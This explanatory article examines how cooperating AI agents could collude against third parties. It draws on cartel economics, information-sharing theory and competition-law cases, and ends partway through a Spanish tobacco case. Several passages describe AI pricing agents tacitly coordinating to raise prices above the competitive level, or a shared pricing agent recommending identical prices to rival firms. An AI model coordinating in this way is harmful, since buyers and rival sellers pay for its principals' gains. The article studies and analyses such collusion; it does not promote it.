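# Designing cooperative AI agents that do not collude against third parties

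## How cooperation between agents can harm people outside it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. Agents already book travel, reorder stock and adjust prices, and they increasingly deal with other agents as they do so. *Agentic AI* (Suarez, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which one agent telephoned a hotel to reserve a room and the hotel's agent answered.

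Agents that act for different principals often do better when they coordinate. For example, two carriers' agents can take turns at a loading bay, and a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can find a delivery date that suits both. The research field of cooperative AI aims to help AI agents, and the people using them, reach outcomes that are better for those involved.

An arrangement can benefit its participants by harming someone else. If the agents of every petrol station in a town coordinate to keep prices high, the stations earn more at the drivers' expense. The drivers are third parties, people affected by an arrangement they have no part in. Rival sellers and workers can also be third parties. Coordination that enriches its participants at third parties' expense is collusion, and governments have legislated against it among human firms since the nineteenth century.

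### How cooperative AI research has treated the danger

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's agenda and defines its scope narrowly, as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, improve their joint welfare. One of its examples is a car in heavy traffic that wants to cross several lanes. A second car will make room only if the first can commit to moving on and not staying in the second car's lane. Another is pandemic preparedness, where all states would gain from investing in vaccines together and reporting outbreaks promptly, but struggle to trust each other to do so. Four capabilities help in such cases: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms or legal systems.

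A price-fixing cartel needs the same abilities as any other cooperating group. Its members have to understand each other's costs, communicate, commit to a price and punish whoever undercuts it. Dafoe and colleagues list this problem first among the possible downsides of cooperative AI research. They point to reputation systems on the dark web, which help criminals trust one another, and to bidders who collude in auctions. They also observe that competition is useful because it rewards effort, reveals private information and allocates resources. That is why societies forbid students to share answers in an exam and firms to coordinate their prices.

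They nevertheless propose, as a starting hypothesis, that large and widely spread gains in cooperative skill tend to improve welfare overall. They reason that cooperation by definition benefits the cooperators, and that these direct gains will often outweigh the second-order harm to outsiders. Better cooperation may also bring better coercion, but gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who both train stay about level. Large inclusive structures also seem to have done better than small parasitic ones throughout history, from single cells to nation states.

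These arguments concern the total effect across many settings, and Dafoe and colleagues say that the strength of the first depends on the setting. They therefore offer little reassurance to the customers of a particular market. The cancelling argument works only if the other side also gets better, and people who buy petrol or rent flats seldom bargain as a group. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, plausibly favours cooperation over coercion, since an agent can ignore a channel that does not benefit it. This suggestion has a similar gap, because being able to ignore a channel protects the agent receiving the messages but not a buyer when two sellers both benefit from theirs.

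*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report with more than forty authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes, lists collusion as one of three ways in which groups of agents go wrong. Agents collude when they work together in a setting, such as a market, where people do not want them to. The other two failures are miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to work together.

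A remedy for conflict between agents can make collusion easier. To reduce conflict, Hammond and colleagues recommend, among other measures, methods by which agents learn to reward each other for cooperating. Two pricing agents could use such a method to reward each other for keeping prices high. Researchers who build tools for cooperation have begun to warn of this kind of risk. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms that sustain cooperation between language-model agents, warns that agents may cooperate while disregarding everyone else's interests, and advises caution in using the work. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion as an open challenge for the field.

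### What counts as collusion

Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as "unwanted cooperation", which doesn't specify who must find it unwanted. They note that collusion has no universal definition, but that the word usually suggests secrecy and often a breach of some law or rule. These criteria fit AI agents poorly, because two pricing programs may operate openly and existing law may not cover what they do. Intent is also a poor criterion, since it is hard to ascribe to a simple trading algorithm. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) leaves both secrecy and intent out of its definition, on the ground that the harm is the same with or without them.

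Defined by its effect, collusion is coordination that benefits its participants by making third parties worse off than they would be if the participants acted independently. The outcome expected if they acted independently is the competitive baseline, and every claim of harm or benefit depends on it.

In explicit collusion, the parties agree on a price by exchanging messages. In tacit collusion, they reach the same price without communicating, by responding to each other's conduct. For example, one seller raises its price, the other follows, and each learns that if it cuts its price, the other will too. Hammond and colleagues expect this distinction to blur for AI agents, whose communication may look nothing like a human conversation. They add that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause, even if the systems don't communicate. This might happen when two firms rent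 the same model.

### Two sellers and their buyers

A market in which two sellers offer the same product illustrates the definition. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they bring to market, and each unit costs 10 to make and deliver. Each seller decides how many units to sell.

Suppose the two sellers decide independently. If one brings *b* units, the other earns most by bringing (90 − *b*)/2. When each brings 30, neither can earn more by changing its own amount. Together they sell 60 units at a price of 40 and earn 30 on each, for a total of 1,800. Buyers gain as well, because most of them would have paid more than 40. The difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay, called the buyers' surplus, is the area of a triangle 60 units wide and 60 high, which is 1,800.

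If the sellers act as a single monopoly, their joint profit is highest at 45 units and a price of 55, where it reaches 2,025. The sellers gain 225, while the buyers' surplus falls by 787.5, to 1,012.5. The remaining 562.5 of the buyers' loss is surplus that nobody receives, because the sellers no longer make 15 units that buyers valued at more than their production cost.

The sellers might instead share warehouses and delivery vans, cut their cost per unit to 4, and keep competing. They then sell 64 units at 36 each, and sellers and buyers each end with 2,048, which is 248 more than at the start.

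There is also a fourth possibility, in which the sellers share the vans and fix the output too.

| Arrangement | Unit cost | Units sold | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Joint monopoly | 10 | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 |
| Shared logistics, still competing | 4 | 64 | 36 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Shared logistics and joint monopoly | 4 | 48 | 52 | 2,304 | 1,152 |

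Sellers can form a cartel while working together on a useful project. In the last row, their project does reduce costs, but buyers are still 648 worse off than if the sellers had never cooperated.

The numbers also show that the hopeful hypothesis of Dafoe and colleagues does not hold in every case. In the plain monopoly case, the second-order harm to outsiders is three and a half times the direct gain to the cooperators. Whether cooperation is beneficial overall depends on what the parties cooperate about.

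Profit alone is not enough to tell which kind of cooperation has taken place, since the sellers earn slightly more from honest logistics (2,048) than from the monopoly at the old cost (2,025). Researchers therefore often report a collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the agents capture, where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly. If our sellers, at a unit cost of 10, hold the price at 46, they sell 54 units and earn 1,944. This is 144 more than they would earn under competition, out of a possible 225, so the index is 0.64. The index is misleading if its baseline is wrong. Sellers who only share vans would score 1.10, higher than a monopoly, if measured against the old costs, but they score 0 when both ends of the scale are recalculated at a unit cost of 4. Experimenters know the baseline exactly because they set the costs, but anyone measuring collusion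 in a real market has to estimate it.

The word "by" in the definition also excludes some harm to third parties. Suppose the market has a third seller, with a cost of 10 and no share in the vans. Before the scheme, each seller earns 506.25 at a price of 32.5. Afterwards the price drops to 29.5, buyers gain 207, and the outsider's profit falls to 380.25. This harms a third party, but it is not collusion, because the partners' gain comes from cheaper delivery. Any firm that improves its service hurts its rivals in the same way. A partnership that tried to weaken the outsider by denying it access to essential facilities would be harder to defend.

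### What competition law prohibits and permits

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their trade associations, and concerted practices that have the object or effect of restricting competition. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. The Chapter I prohibition in the UK's Competition Act 1998 applies much the same rule to trade within the United Kingdom. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade.

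EU, UK and US law all treat a bare agreement to fix prices severely. In EU and UK law it is a restriction by object, conduct so harmful by its nature that the authority need not prove actual effects. US courts condemn it outright, or per se. They judge most other arrangements under the rule of reason, which weighs actual harms against benefits.

The law permits much cooperation because of cases like the one in the third row of the table. Article 101 exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress; give consumers a fair share of the benefit; impose only the restrictions needed for the improvement; and not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. UK law has a matching exemption. An agreement to share vans while continuing to compete would have a good claim to exemption. An agreement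 that also fixed output would not, since two firms can share a van without agreeing how much to sell.

Technical standards, such as communication protocols, are another form of cooperation that the law often allows. Suarez and colleagues point out that agents from different makers need common protocols to talk to each other, and that several already exist. They also warn that whoever controls a dominant protocol could shut competitors out of it.

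The prohibitions have a gap for agents because they require some agreement or contact between firms, and tacit collusion may involve neither. The law firm Linklaters says in its *Agentic AI* that parallel conduct without an agreement or concerted practice is not in itself unlawful, and that separating it from illegal signalling has always been hard. A practical reason for the rule is that a court can order two station owners to stop meeting but can hardly order one to ignore the other's price sign.

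Algorithms make that compromise harder to sustain. Appel (2024) revisits a warning by the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke that software could let firms coordinate without an agreement, the main requirement of section 1. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority accepts in *AI and collusion* (2026) that advanced systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate even if no human meant them to. In experiments reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models reached prices above the competitive level. Sethi contends in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) that US law already covers such conduct, because the assumptions that justify tolerating tacit collusion between human-run companies do not hold for algorithms. This is one scholar's theory of the statute, and Sethi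 acknowledges that the more common view among scholars is that the law has a gap.

Exchanging information falls between a signed cartel and silent matching. Firms compete partly because each is unsure what its rivals will do next, a condition known as strategic uncertainty. Sharing competitively sensitive information, such as a planned price, reduces that uncertainty and can influence what a rival does. Firms can also share information indirectly through a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common intermediary (the hub), such as a software supplier. Suarez and colleagues imagine five manufacturers of the same part who each give the same agent their costs and capacity and ask it for the most profitable price. The agent could use all five sets of figures to recommend the same price to everyone without any of the manufacturers knowing.

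### Collisions and collusion

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2025) observe in *Navigating the Space Between Collision and Collusion in an Economy of AI Agents* that agents will inevitably meet as people delegate more tasks to them and give them more autonomy. This raises two separate questions of alignment, the match between what AI systems do and what people want. One is whether each agent serves its own user's goals, and the other is whether the whole population of agents serves society's. Agents must coordinate to collaborate effectively, and too little coordination produces collisions. In some settings, however, coordination does damage, and too much of it there produces collusion.

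An agent can do well on the first question and badly on the second. In the two-seller market, an agent that helps bring about the monopoly price raises its principal's profit from 900 to 1,012.5, so the principal sees nothing wrong. Such agents will not be confined to large firms with research departments. In slides for a talk in April 2025, the same three economists noted that language models come already trained, which cuts or removes the cost of training for a particular trade and lowers the barrier to using them.

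A regulator's simplest options are to ban all contact between competitors' agents or to allow it freely, and each solves half of the problem. Even if a ban ended collusion altogether, buyers would keep their surplus of 1,800 but miss out on the 248 they would have gained from shared logistics. If the regulator allows free contact, buyers gain 248 when the sellers cooperate only on logistics and lose 648 when they also fix output. On these figures, free contact is better for buyers on average only if the sellers limit themselves to logistics more than about 72% of the time.

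To avoid choosing between the two, a regulator could try to let agents discuss vans but forbid them to discuss sales. This is difficult because a shared delivery system records how much each seller ships, and sellers in this market compete on that quantity.

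## Economic theory: which information helps rivals collude

Whether shared delivery records help two sellers collude depends on what a cartel needs to know. Competition authorities still use the answer that the economist George Stigler gave in 1964. As the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) summarises it, rivals who want to coordinate must reach a common understanding, monitor whether everyone keeps to it, and credibly threaten to punish anyone who doesn't.

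Reaching an understanding can be difficult, even in the two-seller market. The sellers earn the most together if each brings 22.5 units, but both would also earn more than under competition if each brought 25, or if one brought 21 and the other 24. Without contact, each has to guess which of these the other has in mind. Exchanging planned prices or quantities means they don't have to guess. Sales figures help the sellers monitor each other, and getting them quickly also makes punishment more effective, since a cheat has less time to profit before the others respond.

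### How long a cheat can go unnoticed

If both sellers keep to the monopoly output, each earns 1,012.5 per period. If one cheats while the other still brings 22.5 units, the cheat's most profitable output is (90 − 22.5)/2, or 33.75 units. The price falls from 55 to 43.75. The cheat earns 1,139.06, 126.56 more than it would by complying, and the other seller's profit drops to 759.38.

Suppose that once the loyal seller discovers the cheating, both go back to competing permanently and earn 900 each. This threat is credible because competing is each seller's best response to a rival that competes. Whether it deters cheating depends on how much the sellers care about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, the weight a seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. It lies between 0 and 1 and is lower if the seller is impatient or doubts that the market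 will last.

If a cheat goes unnoticed for *k* periods, it earns 1,139.06 in each of them and 900 in every period after that. Weighting each period by δ and averaging, complying is at least as good as cheating when

1,012.5 ≥ (1 − δ^k) × 1,139.06 + δ^k × 900.

This simplifies to δ^k ≥ 9/17, so δ must be at least about 0.53 if the loyal seller notices after one period, and about 0.85 if it notices after four.

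Slow detection makes collusion harder, but patient sellers can still collude despite long delays. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, collusion survives any detection delay up to 63 periods. A seller that discounts the future at 5% a year would still keep to the agreement if cheating took 13 years to detect, however often the seller revised its output.

That result assumes that cheating is always detected eventually and that the market stays the same until then. New sellers might enter, for example, and take the profits that made complying worthwhile. The punishment doesn't have to last forever, though. If δ is 0.99 and detection takes one period, two periods of competition are enough to deter cheating, because they cost the cheater about 222 against a gain of 127.

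### When a low price might mean cheating or weak demand

Uncertainty about whether anyone has cheated is a bigger obstacle. A seller that sees the price drop to 43.75 cannot tell from the price alone whether its rival cheated or both sellers complied and every buyer became willing to pay 11.25 less. If it ignores low prices, its rival can cheat safely, but if it responds to every low price, it will often punish a rival that has done nothing wrong.

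Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel that polices itself under these conditions. Its members compete for a fixed number of periods whenever the price falls below a trigger level, and then return to the collusive output. Price wars break out even though nobody has cheated. The members can't agree to skip them, because cheating would then be profitable.

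These wars reduce the sellers' profit and benefit the buyers. Suppose demand slumps this badly in one period out of ten, and leave aside the losses from the slump itself. At δ = 0.99, a one-period war is too short to deter cheating in the two-seller market, but a two-period war is long enough. With two-period wars, the sellers compete a sixth of the time. Their joint profit averages 1,987.5, a collusion index of 0.83, and the buyers' surplus averages 1,143.75.

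If the sellers could see each other's shipments, they would know when a low price was not caused by cheating and could collude without interruption. They would gain 37.5 per period, and the buyers would lose 131.25. Information about past sales can therefore harm buyers even in a market where the sellers already collude.

### Five features that change the risk

The OECD lists five features of information that affect how useful it is to a cartel. Courts and regulators consider much the same features when they judge an information exchange.

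Whether information helps rivals collude depends first on its subject. The most sensitive subject is whatever the firms compete on, which is usually price when firms set prices. When they instead choose how much to produce, as in some commodity and electricity markets, figures on output or capacity can be at least as revealing. News about costs and demand is less direct, though it can help a cartel tell a real change in market conditions from a price cut. Technical and logistical information usually carries less risk, as long as it is unrelated to what the firms compete on. Delivery records from the shared vans do not meet this condition if they show each seller's total shipments.

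The age of the data and the frequency of reports together determine the detection lag, *k*. If the sellers set output weekly and receive weekly reports of three-week-old figures, a cheat has about four weeks before its rival finds out. Old figures are less useful for monitoring, and a single report is less useful than a regular series. Future plans are the most sensitive, because they let a rival learn what a firm will do in advance. Pricing software has shortened these lags. The OECD notes that firms can now observe rivals continuously and respond within minutes.

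The level of detail matters because a cartel wants to know which member cheated. Sales figures for named firms show this directly, whereas an industry total may not. But if there are only two sellers, each can subtract its own sales from the total to find the other's.

Firms usually learn little by exchanging information that is already public, and customers can use it too. But some information is technically public yet takes too much work to collect. Automated tools can now collect posted prices with almost no effort, so the OECD considers the presumption that public information is safe weaker than it used to be.

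The danger of a given report also depends on the market. It is greater when there are few sellers, their products are similar, demand is stable and newcomers find it hard to enter. It is also greater in an opaque market, where sellers could otherwise learn little about each other.

### Industry totals and unverified reports

Competition authorities have usually treated industry totals as fairly safe, reasoning that a cartel can't punish a cheat it can't identify. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, challenge this reasoning with a model in which firms can cut prices secretly and see only their own sales. One firm's sales vary a lot, partly because customers drift from seller to seller, so a firm can infer little from a bad month about whether a rival has cut its price. The industry total is much steadier because this drift largely cancels out. A secret price cut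 attracts extra purchases and is likely to raise the total noticeably.

Firms can learn from accurate industry totals that somebody cheated. They don't need to know who, since a price war hurts the cheat along with everyone else. Under suitable conditions, publishing these totals raises the industry's profits from a low level to nearly the monopoly level. Awaya and Krishna point to a cartel of copper-tube makers that circulated totals without company figures through a statistics bureau. They also mention that Japan's competition authority refused to allow even totals in the titanium sponge industry, which had only two firms.

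Their result depends on the data being accurate, but unverified reports can also help a cartel. In an earlier paper, *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), Awaya and Krishna studied firms that tell each other their sales but can never check the figures. When all the firms charge the agreed price, their sales tend to rise and fall together. A firm that secretly undercuts the others breaks this link and can no longer guess from its own sales what its rivals will report. It then struggles to invent a matching figure, and a mismatch sets off a price war.

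*Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) considers markets where reliable sales data appear only after a delay. Members of several cartels exchanged sales figures every week or month, although they could check them only about a year later. This is puzzling, because a firm that undercuts its rivals could also lie about its sales.

Spector resolves the puzzle by distinguishing misreporting from undercutting. The reliable data, when they arrive, always expose a firm that misreported its sales, so the threat of a price war deters lying and the cartel never has to carry it out. Undercutting is harder to prove because a jump in one firm's sales might be luck. Since the early reports are truthful, the cartel can correct such jumps at once by having the firm that sold more than its share sell less for a while so the others catch up. Without the reports, the firms would have to rely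 more on price wars. Spector proves that, in some markets, firms can charge near-monopoly prices in every period only with this kind of communication.

Both results weaken the idea that unverifiable messages are harmless. A rule that delays the release of reliable data may not help much if firms can exchange unverified figures in the meantime.

### List prices and private price exchanges

Many firms publish a list price and then negotiate a discount with each customer. *Collusion through Coordination of Announcements* (Harrington and Ye, 2019) explains how such firms could gain by coordinating their list prices while still competing on discounts. A US appeals court, in a case about fibreglass insulation, doubted that they would gain much. The paper's explanation is based on how list prices affect buyers.

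In their model, a list price signals to buyers whether a seller's costs are low or high. Suppose a buyer values a part at 100 and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to one seller. If the buyer thinks the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 60, the best offer is 60. If it thinks the range is 40 to 80, the best offer is 70. A low-cost seller would therefore like buyers to think its costs are high, so that it gets the extra 10. When sellers compete, this is risky, because buyers go to whichever seller seems cheaper. If all the sellers announce high costs together, no buyer has a reason to prefer one over another, and the sellers all receive better offers.

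Sellers in this model bid the same as they would under competition, and the whole effect comes from buyers bargaining less hard. The effect shrinks if buyers suspect collusion and give the announcements less weight. Harrington and Ye also find that total welfare can rise, because a buyer with a higher ceiling turns down fewer deals worth making.

A different question is whether privately exchanging prices does any harm if the firms don't agree on anything. European law is strict about such exchanges on the grounds that they reduce strategic uncertainty. Harrington (2022), in *The Anticompetitiveness of a Private Information Exchange of Prices*, calls this claim vague and finds no earlier theory or evidence that less strategic uncertainty by itself raises prices. He then supplies a mechanism in which executives at rival firms each choose a list price and show it to each other. They can still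 influence what customers pay, but only with some effort, such as persuading the sales department to change its discounts.

An executive considering a low price knows that rivals will see it and respond before any customer has bought. A low price would therefore win few customers, so everyone starts higher. This keeps prices higher only if changing a price afterwards is moderately costly. If changing it is free, the prices the executives showed each other aren't commitments, and each firm charges what suits it best. Rivals can't respond to a low price if changing their own costs too much.

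The theory has influenced practice, particularly litigation over a European cartel of truck makers. Harrington discloses that he worked as an expert for the plaintiffs in that litigation. Some other models are more favourable to sharing price information. In one, by Myatt and Ronayne, firms that know each other's list prices charge less on average. Harrington replies that firms could get the same benefit by publishing their list prices, so the result doesn't justify exchanging them privately.

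An AI agent with full control over its principal's prices might be able to change them at almost no cost. In that case Harrington's mechanism would have little effect, though the agents could still use the exchange to agree on a price or monitor each other. The mechanism fits better where an agent sets a starting price and people or other software decide the discounts.

### Pricing software as the hub

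A company that sells pricing software to several competitors trains an algorithm on their data and recommends prices to each. Harrington (2026) argues in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* that such a company would be unusually good at all three of Stigler's tasks. It can adjust the collusive price as demand changes, detect which clients depart from its recommendations because it receives their actual prices, and punish a client by withdrawing the service.

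The same punishment explains why better software can lead to more collusion. In the formal model from *Hub‐and‐Spoke Collusion With a Third‐Party Pricing Algorithm*, the algorithm responds to demand better than a firm could by itself. A client that leaves to undercut the others loses this benefit, so the software company can build in a larger markup before any client is tempted to leave. In the two-seller market, cheating brings in an extra 126.56 per period. If the software is worth more than that to each seller in every period, leaving is unprofitable even for a seller that ignores future profits.

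A real efficiency therefore doesn't prove that an arrangement is harmless. Harrington proposes looking at how prices change as more competitors adopt the software. The clients' prices should rise with the adoption rate if they have an agreement, but their average price should stay about the same if they don't.

An intermediary can also support collusion by withholding information. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models firms that sell identical products. The firm with the lowest price takes the whole market, and only an intermediary can see the state of demand. Undercutting is most tempting in a boom, when the market is worth the most. If the firms knew about the boom, the cartel would have to lower its price to remove the temptation.

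The intermediary does better for its clients by reporting the exact level of demand when it is low, and saying only that demand is high when it is above a threshold. It recommends the same price throughout the high range. Compared with full disclosure, buyers pay more at every level of demand, and at some levels they pay more than a fully informed monopolist would charge. Sugaya and Wolitzky present this as a benchmark and acknowledge that a real software company may not try to maximise its clients' joint profit. Still, their result is a problem for any rule that assumes sharing less information is safer.

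### When buyers gain from sharing

Firms also share information for reasons other than collusion. According to the OECD, sharing can help them decide whether to invest in new capacity, keep an interdependent sector such as finance stable, and maintain supplies in an emergency. The OECD adds that benefits are more likely when the information also reaches people outside the group of competitors, such as customers.

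In the 1980s and 1990s, economists studied what happens when firms share information but still compete. Xavier Vives studied uncertain demand, Carl Shapiro studied uncertain costs, and Michael Raith developed a general model that covers both. According to Vives (2006), *Information Sharing*, the effect on buyers depends on how the firms compete, whether the uncertainty concerns costs or demand, and whether it affects all the firms or only one.

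The two-seller market shows how much this matters. In one case, each seller knows one piece of news about demand, which raises or lowers what buyers will pay by 10 with equal probability. The two pieces are independent, and both affect the whole market. In the other case, demand is certain, but each seller's unit cost is independently 10 above or below its usual level, and only that seller knows which. The table gives the averages.

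| What the sellers do | Profit per seller | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Keep demand news private and compete | 925 | 1,825 |
| Share demand news and compete | 922.2 | 1,844.4 |
| Keep costs private and compete | 925 | 1,825 |
| Share costs and compete | 955.6 | 1,811.1 |
| Share demand news and act as a monopoly | 1,037.5 | 1,037.5 |

Sharing information about demand helps buyers, because sellers supply more when buyers want more. Sharing information about costs helps sellers but harms buyers. The low-cost seller expands and the high-cost seller contracts, which makes production cheaper, but total output varies less, so buyers get fewer periods of unusually high output. If sellers set prices for similar but not identical products, even sharing information about demand tends to harm buyers, because each seller uses it to charge more when demand is strong.

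The sellers in the table earn slightly less when they share demand news and keep competing. Clarke (1983) found the same in a more general model, where firms that choose their output have no mutual incentive to pool what they know about the market unless they may also cooperate afterwards. Clarke considered this unfortunate, because society does best when firms share the information and still compete. The result also gives a regulator some reason to ask why firms in such a market want to share.

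Buyers gain 19.4 from the sharing of demand news if the sellers keep competing, but lose 787.5 if sharing leads to a monopoly. On these figures, sharing hurts buyers on average if it turns competition into collusion more than about 2.4% of the time. If each piece of news moved demand by 20 instead of 10, the gain would be four times as large and the threshold would rise to about 9%.

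## Legal decisions on information passed between competitors

Courts don't have figures this clean and seldom try to estimate them. They first consider the setting in which competitors exchanged the information. The OECD reviewed enforcement across its member countries in 2026 and found three recurring settings: a cartel, a legitimate joint project, and an exchange connected to neither, which lawyers call a standalone exchange. The same sales figures can be evidence of a cartel in one setting and lawful to share in another.

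### Exchanges that serve a cartel

Once an authority has proved that competitors fixed prices or divided up customers, it doesn't have to prove that their exchange of information did harm. The exchange still matters as evidence of the agreement, since many cartels put nothing in writing.

In March 2008, for example, senior executives of three Japanese shutter manufacturers met and discussed the rising price of steel and what they intended to charge. They signed nothing, but all three then raised their prices by about 10%. The companies later argued that the conversation was too general to count as the "meeting of minds" that Japanese law requires. The Tokyo High Court rejected this argument in 2023, holding that a court can infer a meeting of minds when competitors exchange sensitive information and then behave consistently with it. The court also considered that the same companies had been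 rigging bids together.

Competitors can also use information about customers to support a cartel. In 2016, Colombia's competition authority found that rival suppliers of notebooks held "credit committees", where they compared customers' debts and payment periods but also purchase volumes and prices. Lenders also share customer information when they pool borrowers' repayment records, but the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a Spanish credit register in its 2006 *Asnef-Equifax* judgment because the register helped lenders judge borrowers and could make the credit market work better.

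### When the exchange itself is the offence

EU law requires every firm to decide independently how it will behave on the market. A petrol station's owner may watch a rival's price sign and respond to it, but may not ring the rival to ask about tomorrow's price, even if the two make no agreement, because the answer would reduce uncertainty about what the rival will do.

*T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) is the leading case on how little contact between competitors can amount to a concerted practice. In June 2001, representatives of the five Dutch mobile operators met and discussed, among other things, cutting the standard commission they paid dealers for signing up subscribers. The Dutch competition authority fined the operators, and a Dutch court asked the Court of Justice how to apply EU law. The Court of Justice answered that a single meeting can be a concerted practice, even if it concerns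 dealers' commissions rather than prices that consumers pay.

To prove a concerted practice, an authority must show contact between competitors, subsequent conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. The link is hard to prove directly because it depends on how managers made their decisions. Courts therefore presume that a firm that receives a competitor's sensitive information and stays in the market takes it into account. According to the EU's submission to the OECD, the firm can rebut this by publicly distancing itself, for example by telling the others that it doesn't want such information, or by reporting the exchange to the authorities. The presumption also covers one-way disclosure, so a firm can break the law if it receives such information in an unsolicited email and neither objects nor reports it.

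In 2019 Portugal's competition authority fined fourteen banks €225 million for a long-running exchange of information about home loans, consumer credit and business lending. The banks had told each other how much they had lent and their credit spreads, the margins a bank adds to a reference interest rate. The authority did not allege that they had agreed on prices or divided up customers.

A Portuguese court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which confirmed in 2024 that such an exchange can by itself be a restriction by object. The court defined strategic information broadly, as anything competitors don't already know that is likely to reduce their uncertainty about what the others will do on a matter they compete over. Future spreads qualified because banks compete on them directly. The banks escaped the fine because the Lisbon Court of Appeal ruled in February 2025 that the time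 limit for punishing them had passed, but that ruling doesn't change the Court of Justice's interpretation of Article 101.

Even an authority that alleges a restriction by object has to look at the market, as the UK's Nortriptyline Tablets case illustrates. Suppliers of nortriptyline, an antidepressant, told each other about their prices, volumes, delivery dates and plans to enter the market. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2020 that they meant to keep prices up, or at least slow their fall. It pointed out that the suppliers were few, sold similar tablets and competed mainly on price, and that new entrants had been putting pressure on prices. Information about a rival's plans is unusually valuable in such a market. The CMA imposed fines of £1.5 million, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal upheld its approach in 2021.

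Competition authorities used to bring few cases over an information exchange alone. They mostly treated an exchange as a sign of a larger cartel and pursued the cartel. The OECD counted at least ten standalone cases from 2010 onward, most of them in the EU. Of the nine it describes in a table, authorities brought five as restrictions by object and four on the basis of effects.

### Norway's price hunters

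The largest effects case concerns prices that any shopper could read. Three grocery groups, Norgesgruppen, Coop and Rema 1000, take about 95% of Norwegian grocery revenue. In 2010 they agreed on an industry standard for comparative advertising, which let each chain send staff into the others' shops to document the claims in its advertisements. In 2011 they allowed those staff, known as price hunters, to use hand scanners and collect prices in bulk. One chain described a further agreement in 2012 as a "full opening". If a shop manager turned a price hunter away, the chains cited the agreement to regain access. Eventually they checked every product at least daily and some several times a day.

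The chains argued that the prices were public and current, so they revealed nothing about anyone's plans. The Norwegian Competition Authority replied that the agreement changed what each chain could expect when it changed a price. In an example with invented numbers, a chain sells 1,000 packets of coffee a day at 50 kroner, and each packet costs it 35. If it cuts the price to 45 and its rivals do nothing, it sells 2,000 a day, and its daily profit rises from 15,000 to 20,000 kroner. Once the rivals match the cut, it sells only 1,050 a day and earns 10,500. Compared with keeping the price at 50, the chain earns 21,500 kroner more over ten days if its rivals take a week to match the cut, but 35,500 less if they match it after one day.

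Fast scanning has the opposite effect on price rises. Suppose that at 55 kroner the chain sells 500 packets a day while its rivals stay at 50, and 950 once they raise their prices too. Over ten days, it loses 23,000 kroner if they take a week to follow but gains 31,000 if they take a day. It can also test a rise at little risk, because it will soon know whether its rivals have followed and can reverse the rise if they haven't.

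In this example, the chains do not have to agree on a price or punish anyone. Each does what is most profitable given how quickly the others will react. *Norwegian Cartel Enforcement 2025* points out that the authority changed its theory on this question. The authority first alleged that the scanning helped the chains coordinate, but its final allegation was that the scanning weakened each chain's own incentive to compete. It relied on expert reports by Joseph Harrington, whose work on private exchanges of list prices uses similar reasoning. In the chains' internal documents, staff also described some price changes as "signalling" to competitors, which is evidence of something closer to coordination.

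The Competition Appeals Tribunal upheld the decision unanimously in August 2025. It noted that firms may lawfully check each other's prices, but that the chains had done wrong by cooperating on the checking. The chains objected that economists should model grocery pricing as simultaneous, with each firm choosing its prices before seeing the others'. The tribunal answered that such a model suits markets where firms don't learn each other's prices first, and that this was plainly not such a market. Norway's account to the OECD gives no estimate of how much more shoppers paid. The tribunal accepted potential effects as sufficient, provided that the mechanism was actually at work in this market.

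The legal basis of the case affected the size of the fines. According to adeb.no's *The Norwegian Competition Authority fines Norway's three leading grocery chains*, the authority first treated the arrangement as a restriction by object and in 2020 proposed fines of 21 billion kroner. It switched to an effects case in January 2024, after losing another case about the exchange of current prices. The final fines were 4.9 billion kroner, or roughly €420 million. According to Norway's account, the authority set them 90% below the amounts its usual method produced, partly because it had never fined anyone in an effects case before.

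All three chains have gone to court. The appeal opened on 12 October 2026 (Kausland and Litland, 2026, *Prisjegersaken starter i Gulating lagmannsrett i dag*), and Coop was still contesting its fine in court on 22 November (Madsen, 2026, *Iskolde midt i retssag*). Norway's authority expects a verdict in the first half of 2027, so the most detailed ruling on public prices may not be final.

### Proving what would have happened otherwise

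In an effects case, the authority has to compare the market with what would have happened without the exchange (the counterfactual). The Norwegian tribunal accepted that the chains would have had fewer and older prices without their agreement, and didn't require the authority to say how many fewer.

In 2025, Spain's National High Court annulled a 2019 decision by the Spanish competition authority, the CNMC, and with it a fine of €21.9 million. The CNMC had found that Philip Morris, Altadis and JTI unlawfully obtained daily sales figures for each other's cigarettes, broken down by product and province. The figures came from Logista, the dominant wholesaler, which acted as the hub. The court annulled the decision even though the information was risky by the usual criteria, since it was recent, detailed and private, and the market had few sellers.

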